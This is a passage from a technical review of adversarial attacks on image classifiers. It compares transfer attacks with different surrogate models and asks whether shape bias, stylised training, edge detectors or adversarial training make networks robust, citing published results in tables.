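Repainting alone added only 8 percentage points. The attack gained more from keeping the images recognisable, partly by restoring half of the original texture. Mummadi and colleagues also got their best results from blends in their training experiments on corrupted images. Style changes therefore seem most useful, for attack or defence, when the result still resembles a photograph.

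The comparison for STM is fairer than the one for StyLess because STM's best rival also averaged 20 gradients per step. That rival, which randomly alters the strength of different spatial frequencies, reached 86.7% on Inception-ResNet-v2. STM's lead was larger on three networks with ensemble adversarial training, where it scored 46.3% to 68.3%, compared with 34.9% to 58.2% for the rival. Style changes therefore provide a benefit beyond that of extra computation, but other strong alterations provide most of the same benefit.

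Neither paper attacked a SIN, SIN-IN or AugMix network. These attacks might do well against the SIN model, since they look for perturbations that survive a change of style, but this is a guess.

### Slightly robust and augmented surrogates

An attacker can also improve a surrogate with a little adversarial training. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, compared ResNet-50 surrogates trained to resist perturbations of different total sizes. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with its own target class, using the logit loss with ε = 16. The table gives targeted success rates on five of the attacked networks. CLIP, in the last row, learned from images and captions instead of ImageNet labels.

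| Attacked network | Ordinary surrogate | Trained with a total of 0.1 | Trained with a total of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

For convolutional networks, attacks succeeded most often when the surrogate had trained on perturbations with a total size of 0.1, which are almost invisible. Springer and colleagues suggest that an ordinary surrogate relies partly on features that few other networks share, whereas a slightly robust one relies on features that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested. A surrogate trained to resist much larger perturbations would ignore many of the easily changed features that ordinary networks use, so perturbations made with it would not change them.

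In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain the peak as a trade-off between smoothness and similarity. A surrogate is smooth if its gradient changes little when the image changes, which they measure by the largest curvature of the loss. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the attacked model's. A smooth surrogate's gradient stays useful farther from the original image, but the attack also needs that gradient to be similar to the attacked model's. Adversarial training steadily improves smoothness and reduces similarity, and the smoothness gained outweighs the similarity lost only when the training budget is small.

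Zhang and colleagues tested augmentation by training surrogates on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet with Mixup, CutMix (which pastes part of one photograph into another), Cutout or softened labels. All four reduced gradient similarity, and stronger alterations usually reduced it more. Their effects on smoothness varied, but all four made the surrogate worse for transfer attacks.

This suggests how unusual training images could protect the attacked model. The cosine between two gradients is the same whichever network is the surrogate, so if a training method makes a surrogate less similar to ordinary networks, it makes a defended model less similar to an ordinary surrogate by the same amount. By this account, AugMix or stylised training could reduce transfer by making a network different, whether or not the difference involves texture. But the attacker still controls the surrogate's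 smoothness, and Zhang and colleagues built stronger surrogates by combining a penalty on large input gradients with a training method that preserves similarity. DRA's loss contains such a penalty, which may explain part of its success.

AugMix only partly follows the pattern of the augmentations that Zhang and colleagues tested. In the DRA study, replacing an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate with an AugMix one lowered the plain attack's untargeted success rate on ResNet-152 from 61.3% to 56.5%, but raised it on Inception-v3 from 20.9% to 27.7%. An attacker could therefore sometimes gain from using AugMix too.

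Augmentation can also increase transfer when nearly every network uses it, as with the random crops that S4ST exploits. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with standard random crops, milder crops or none. The networks trained with milder crops were less useful as surrogates for attacks that transform the image, and were also harder to fool when attacked. Halving the strength of the crops reduced clean accuracy only from 76.1% to 75.2%, but removing them reduced it to 69.0%. Few networks train on stylised images, so stylised training is unlikely to create the same shared weakness.

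### Is the SIN model's resistance a mismatch with ordinary surrogates?

Liu and colleagues' 2026 comparison of TTP, M3D and S4ST also includes several other attacks that use a ResNet-50 surrogate. DRA and SASD-WS retrain the surrogate on ImageNet. The attack in the third row of the table uses the slightly robust surrogate from Springer's group. CFM keeps an ordinary surrogate but mixes features from unaltered images into its calculations. The figures are targeted success rates.

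| Attack | SIN model | AugMix | Five ordinary convolutional networks | Five vision transformers | Adversarial training, 0.5 per pixel value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRA | 90.2% | 86.5% | 58.3% to 69.2% | 46.6% to 69.1% | 71.8% |
| SASD-WS | 88.3% | 95.3% | 85.2% to 93.3% | 47.2% to 70.4% | 20.8% |
| Slightly robust surrogate | 41.5% | 85.0% | 55.1% to 72.9% | 35.1% to 50.9% | 31.7% |
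| CFM | 79.6% | 96.0% | 81.7% to 91.0% | 49.4% to 72.7% | 26.5% |

Both attacks with a retrained surrogate fooled the SIN model about 90% of the time, compared with 68.1% for S4ST and 27.8% for TTP. DRA fooled it more often than any of the ordinary convolutional networks. That comparison exaggerates the SIN model's weakness, because the SIN model is a ResNet-50 like the surrogate and the ordinary networks are not. But DRA also fooled the SIN model about 80% of the time when the surrogate was VGG-19 or DenseNet-121, so neither a shared architecture nor inherited weights can explain most of its success.

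Much of the SIN model's resistance therefore seems to come from a mismatch with the features that attacks on ordinary surrogates usually change. An attack that uses a better surrogate, or makes better use of an ordinary one, can change other features to which the SIN model still responds. CFM's 79.6% shows that the surrogate does not always need retraining. A slightly robust surrogate is not enough, although it beat both SASD-WS and CFM against the network adversarially trained with a budget of 0.5.

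The mismatch could still be in texture. Ordinary attacks might rely heavily on textures that the SIN model does not use, while DRA adds more of the target object's shape. In one targeted example, DRA gave a tree frog visible features of corn, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure whether the attacked networks responded to the shape of the cob or the pattern of its kernels. Premise 4 might then hold for many attacks on ordinary surrogates but not provide a dependable defence, because the attacker chooses both the surrogate and the method.

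Even 90% may not be the limit. None of the attacks in the 2026 comparison used a surrogate trained on Stylized-ImageNet. An attacker who suspected stylised training could easily try one, since the code for making the images is public.

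## Whether shape bias itself gives adversarial robustness

Adversarial training makes a network favour shape, but networks that learn to favour shape in other ways gain little protection. The SIN model has a shape bias of 81%, yet it was less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 under a white-box attack. Robustness seems to depend less on shape bias than on how much an attacker can change the features a network uses within the perturbation budget.

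### What adversarial training does to a network

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three convolutional networks. They limited the total size of each training perturbation to 3, a root-mean-square change of about 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. They then tested each network with the cue-conflict test and a white-box attack of the same strength as in training. Each cell gives the ordinary network's figure first.

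| Network | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 26% to 65% | 56.5% to 39.8% | 0.2% to 22.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 25% to 66% | 69.8% to 43.6% | 0.1% to 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% to 70% | 76.1% to 57.9% | 0.4% to 36.1% |

Results from other tests were mostly consistent with this. On photographs that both ResNet-50s had classified correctly, shuffling the tiles reduced accuracy to 58% for the ordinary network and 34% for the adversarially trained one. On silhouettes, the ordinary network scored 4% and the adversarially trained one 22%. Results on stylised images were less clear, as adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 10.7% to 15.6% but lowered GoogLeNet's from 13.7% to 12.5%.

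Chen and colleagues attribute part of the robustness to smoother filters, whose neighbouring weights have similar values. A simplified filter covering four pixels in a row shows why this could help.

| Pixel values or changes | Smooth filter (−1, −1, 1, 1) | Rough filter (−1, 1, −1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An edge: 100, 100, 120, 120 | 40 | 0 |
| An alternating change: −2, 2, −2, 2 | 0 | 8 |
| A change in wider bands: 2, 2, −2, −2 | −8 | 0 |

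The smooth filter detects the edge and ignores the alternating change. An attacker who knows its weights can still use wider bands, but these only reduce the filter's output from 40 to 32. This agrees with the finding by Yin's group that perturbations made on an adversarially trained network are mostly low-frequency.

Smoothness cannot be the whole explanation. The average difference between neighbouring weights fell by about 40% in AlexNet and GoogLeNet but rose slightly in ResNet-50, which gained the most robustness. Chen and colleagues also found that adversarial training made individual filters respond more to colours and textures and less to whole objects. Some texture detectors helped classify images by shape, so a network can be shape-biased without consisting of shape detectors.

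These results do not establish that shape bias causes robustness. Adversarial training penalises a network for using any feature an attacker can easily change. Many such features are probably fine textures, so the network may come to favour shape as a side effect. Stylised training discourages only texture, so the network can still rely on a faint outline that an attacker could erase.

### Shape bias and robustness in 48 networks

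Gavrikov and Keuper looked for a relationship between shape bias and robustness in 48 ResNet-50s. One had the original training, 15 were adversarially trained (including one with a budget of zero), and 12 used augmentation. The rest were ten with newer training recipes, six that learned by comparing images, three with stylised training and one with fixed random filters. The white-box attack took 40 steps with ε = 0.5, and its steps were too large, which may have made all the networks look somewhat more robust than they were.

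The table gives a selection of their results. The last column divides accuracy under attack by clean accuracy.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 21% | 76.2% | 18.4% | 24% |
| SIN model | 81% | 60.2% | 12.3% | 20% |
| AugMix | 30% | 77.5% | 31.0% | 40% |
| NoisyMix, another augmentation method | 32% | 77.1% | 50.7% | 66% |
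| Newer torchvision recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 39.9% | 50% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | 37% | 73.7% | 65.1% | 88% |
| Adversarial, ε = 1 | 45% | 72.0% | 66.4% | 92% |
| Adversarial, ε = 8 | 72% | 54.5% | 52.6% | 96% |

Gavrikov and Keuper found no significant rank correlation between shape bias and accuracy under attack among the networks without adversarial training. AugMix and NoisyMix have almost the same shape bias, but their accuracy under attack differs by 20 percentage points. The newer torchvision recipe produced less shape bias than ordinary training but more than twice its accuracy under attack.

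The SIN model scored low partly because its clean accuracy was low, but it also kept a smaller share of that accuracy under attack than the ordinary network did. The SIN-IN model scored 22.5% under attack and its fine-tuned version scored 21.2%, both slightly above the ordinary network.

Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack rose with shape bias, peaked at a shape bias of about 50%, and then fell. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a balance of shape and texture may work best. However, the fall comes from lower clean accuracy. The share of clean accuracy kept under attack continued to rise, from 92% at a training budget of 1 to 96% at a budget of 8. An attack with ε = 0.5 is too small to show much of the benefit of training against larger perturbations, so a stronger attack would probably move the peak towards more shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper also warn that the most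 robust networks all had adversarial training, which could create a correlation between shape bias and robustness even if one does not cause the other.

Robustness was more clearly related to low frequencies. When fine detail was filtered out of photographs, networks that kept more of their clean accuracy tended to be more robust. Averaged over four filter strengths, the ordinary network kept 63% of its clean accuracy, and those adversarially trained with budgets from 0.5 to 8 kept 73% to 78%. The SIN model kept only 56%, so it seems to depend on fine detail more than the ordinary network does, which may help explain its poor score. But AugMix kept 74% and was still much less robust than the adversarially trained networks.

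A larger white-box attack removes even the small advantage of the fine-tuned SIN-IN model. Orhan and Lake (2019), in *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition*, attacked the model and an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of about 15 for a typical photograph, and both fell to 0% accuracy. Targeted perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-18 left the SIN-IN model with 69.9% accuracy and the ordinary ResNet-50 with 67.8%, but 0.8 points of that gap already existed on unaltered images. Kim's group measured the SIN-IN model's shape bias at only 23%, so the experiment is a weak test of the effect of a strong shape bias.

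Orhan and Lake got a larger difference by adding a memory of the training images. The model then labels a new image by comparing its features with those of all 1.28 million training images. When the attacker targeted the underlying network and ignored the memory, accuracy was 17.0% with the ordinary network's features and 33.6% with the SIN-IN network's. When the attack took the memory into account, accuracy was 0.1% with either set of features. The stylised features therefore helped only when the attacker did not fully know the defence.

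*Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (2019) reports that shape-biased ResNet-50s were still vulnerable to universal perturbations, which each work on many images, but through different features. Similarly, in the transfer results, the SIN model resisted many attacks made on ordinary surrogates but not those made on better ones.

### Sensitivity to noise at different frequencies

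*Spatial-Frequency Channels, Shape Bias, and Adversarial Robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) compares how people and networks recognise low-contrast grey photographs with added noise. The researchers added noise in one range of spatial frequencies at a time and recorded which ranges prevented recognition. People are sensitive to noise in a range about one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency is twice its lowest. Networks are sensitive to a wider range, so noise that does not affect people can mislead networks.

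According to Gavrikov and Keuper, the study found that properties of this range correlated strongly with shape bias, and with robustness among adversarially trained networks. But adversarial training made the range even wider, so although networks became more like people in preferring shape, their sensitivity to noise became less human.

Gavrikov and Keuper repeated the test with all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, rather than about 30 per condition, and adjusted for the poor accuracy of adversarially trained networks on low-contrast images. A wider range correlated with greater robustness among adversarially trained networks, but with lower robustness among the others. Since the direction of this correlation depends on the training method, the width of the range is unlikely to determine robustness by itself. The centre of the range did not correlate with performance on any of their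 benchmarks.

### The same images with different labels

The best evidence that learning from shape helps comes from Li and colleagues' shape-texture debiased training. They trained three versions of their model on images whose shape and texture came from different classes. One version learned only the shape's class, one learned only the texture's class, and the debiased version learned from labels weighted 80% to shape and 20% to texture. Gavrikov and Keuper included all three in their white-box tests.

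| Labels on the conflicting images | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No conflicting images used | 21% | 76.2% | 18.4% |
| Texture | 20% | 75.3% | 16.8% |
| Shape | 28% | 76.2% | 25.2% |
| Both | 26% | 76.9% | 26.0% |

The shape and texture versions trained on equally varied images, so variety cannot explain the gap of 8 percentage points between them. This answers the objection Mummadi's group raised about corruptions. Learning from shape seems to give some resistance, but the gain is small at a tiny perturbation budget, and the version that also learned from texture did just as well.

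Li and colleagues themselves used a one-step attack with ε = 16. Debiased training raised accuracy from 17.1% to 27.4% for ResNet-50 and from 23.1% to 34.4% for ResNet-101. A single step is a weak test because it follows the gradient at the original image, which may point in a poor direction once the image has changed by 16 levels. The ordinary ResNet-50's 17.1% is close to the 18.4% it scored against the 40-step attack, although that attack could change each pixel by only 1/32 as much.

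The gain survived the small many-step attack, with the debiased network scoring 26.0% against the ordinary network's 18.4%. It would almost certainly not survive a many-step attack with ε = 16, because the debiased network had already lost two thirds of its accuracy at ε = 0.5.

Even the one-step results do not consistently favour shape. The SIN model scored 5.6%, well below the ordinary network. The best score in the comparison, 41.0%, came from combining CutMix with another augmentation method, although that model recognised fewer stylised images than the ordinary network (5.0% against 7.4%). *Shape Biased CNNs Are Not Always Superior in Out of Distribution Robustness* (2024) argues for using both cues, and its method adjusts how much shape and texture features contribute for each image.

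### Classifiers that see edges

A more direct way to force a classifier to rely on shape is to give it only the edges in an image. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?*, tested this with three edge detectors: a neural network; Canny, a standard method that marks places where brightness changes sharply; and Robust Canny, their own version of Canny, which ignores brightness changes below a threshold.

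The Canny edge detector makes yes-or-no decisions that give an attacker no useful gradient, so an attack that ignored this would fail and make the defence look strong. The researchers therefore replaced those decisions with smooth approximations when computing the gradient. On Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, they set ε to 25 and ran the attack for 40 steps.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
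| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.5% |
| Edges from a neural network | 90.2% | 0.2% |
| Edges from Canny | 88.3% | 40.0% |
| Edges from Robust Canny | 87.0% | 76.8% |
| Adversarial training, full images | 87.0% | 72.6% |

All three classifiers relied entirely on edges, yet their accuracy under attack ranged from almost zero to higher than adversarial training achieved. Relying on shape therefore gives robustness only if the edges are also hard for the attacker to change.

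A simplified example shows how the threshold helps. With ε = 4, an attacker can change the difference between two neighbouring pixels by at most 8. If the detector ignores differences below 10, the attacker cannot create an edge on a uniformly coloured wall. An existing edge with a difference of 40 stays at 32 or more, so it also survives. But an edge with a difference of 15 can fall to 7 and disappear. (The real detector also blurs the image and compares more than two pixels.)

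Complicated photographs are harder because they contain many weak edges, and a high threshold discards too many of them. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Sun and colleagues therefore combined Robust Canny with edges from a small neural network. The ImageNet attack used ε = 4.

| ImageNet classifier | Clean accuracy | One step | 10 steps | 40 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.4% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
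| Combined edges | 64.1% | 44.1% | 31.2% | 22.7% |
| Fast adversarial training | 55.5% | 39.6% | 30.5% | 30.2% |

Edges protect the classifier here, since the ordinary network lost all its accuracy. But the edge-based classifier's accuracy fell by 8.5 points between 10 and 40 attack steps, while accuracy with adversarial training had almost levelled off, so a longer attack might reduce the edge-based classifier's accuracy further. The protection on complicated images also seems to come from the threshold. On CIFAR-10, edges from the small neural network alone gave 0.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 36.3% for Robust Canny alone.

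*Edge Detectors Can Make Deep Convolutional Neural Networks More Robust* (2024) adds four learnable edge detectors to ordinary networks and reports better accuracy under both one-step and many-step attacks. The neural edge detector in Sun's experiment failed, which is a reason to be cautious about this result, because training can make an edge detector useful for classification without making it hard to fool.

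More recently, *ShapePuri* (2026) proposed a defence that adds shape information to attacked images using signed distance functions, which record how far each point lies from an outline and on which side. It reports 81.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, which is far higher than stylised training has achieved. However, the defence also uses random transformations, and a high score can be misleading if the attack doesn't account for them, just as an attack on Canny has to account for its yes-or-no decisions.

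Changing shape bias without retraining the filters would allow a cleaner test of whether shape bias causes robustness. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, froze a trained network's filters, changed how widely its pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring outputs, sample the image, and trained a new final layer for each dataset. Accuracy rose from 92.9% to 93.4% on silhouettes but fell from 71.5% to 58.7% on dog breeds. It also fell slightly on sketches, so the change may have weakened the network's use of texture more than it strengthened its use of shape. They did not run adversarial attacks, but attacking the network with and without the change would at least compare two networks with identical filters.

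### What defences built for attacks achieve against transfer

Adversarial training protects against transfer much more reliably than any method that only increases shape bias. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested transfer attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, mostly with ε = 4. LGV, an attack that collects many variants of its surrogate, changed an ordinary ResNet-50's predictions 90.1% of the time. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it succeeded 2.9% of the time, and no other pure transfer attack did better.

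At the usual ε = 16, only three attacks exceeded 20% against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, and all three also queried the attacked model. Transfer attacks at that budget may still be harmful, because the test left out DRA, which had caused errors 63.2% of the time on a network adversarially trained with a budget of 1.

The choice of surrogate again mattered. When Djilani and colleagues replaced ordinary surrogates with adversarially trained ones, attack success rates against robust networks rose by an average of 6.4 percentage points. One attack's success rate against a large adversarially trained transformer rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the same change lowered success rates by an average of 35.2 points. The gradients of adversarially trained networks were more similar to one another than to those of ordinary networks, even when the architectures differed.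 An attacker therefore benefits from knowing how the target model was trained, but the gains against adversarially trained networks were much smaller than those DRA made against the SIN model.

The benchmark also revealed a weakness that resembles the SIN-IN anomaly in a defence that combined an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. This defence ranked second among published defences under a white-box attack, yet several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network responded to perturbations made on ordinary surrogates. The SIN-IN model may have kept a similar weakness through its inherited weights.

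The most resistant networks combined adversarial training with heavy augmentation, and LGV succeeded against them only about 1% of the time at ε = 4. Djilani and colleagues attribute this to the augmentation, but these networks were also larger and had more pretraining. Their results suggest that augmentation may be more useful alongside adversarial training than as a replacement for it.

A defender worried only about transfer can also train for that threat. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed *PubDef* to defend against attackers who use publicly available networks as surrogates, and tested it with 24 such networks and 11 attack methods. On ImageNet, it lost almost no clean accuracy and kept 62% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained network.

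The 36% figure looks much worse than the results in *RobustBlack*, but it comes from the most damaging attack in a large set and includes images that the network would have misclassified anyway. Stylised training sacrifices much clean accuracy, but Sitawarin and colleagues show that a defence against transferred attacks need not do so. However, their defence, PubDef, makes a narrower assumption about the attacker and was not designed for one who retrains a surrogate privately, as in DRA.
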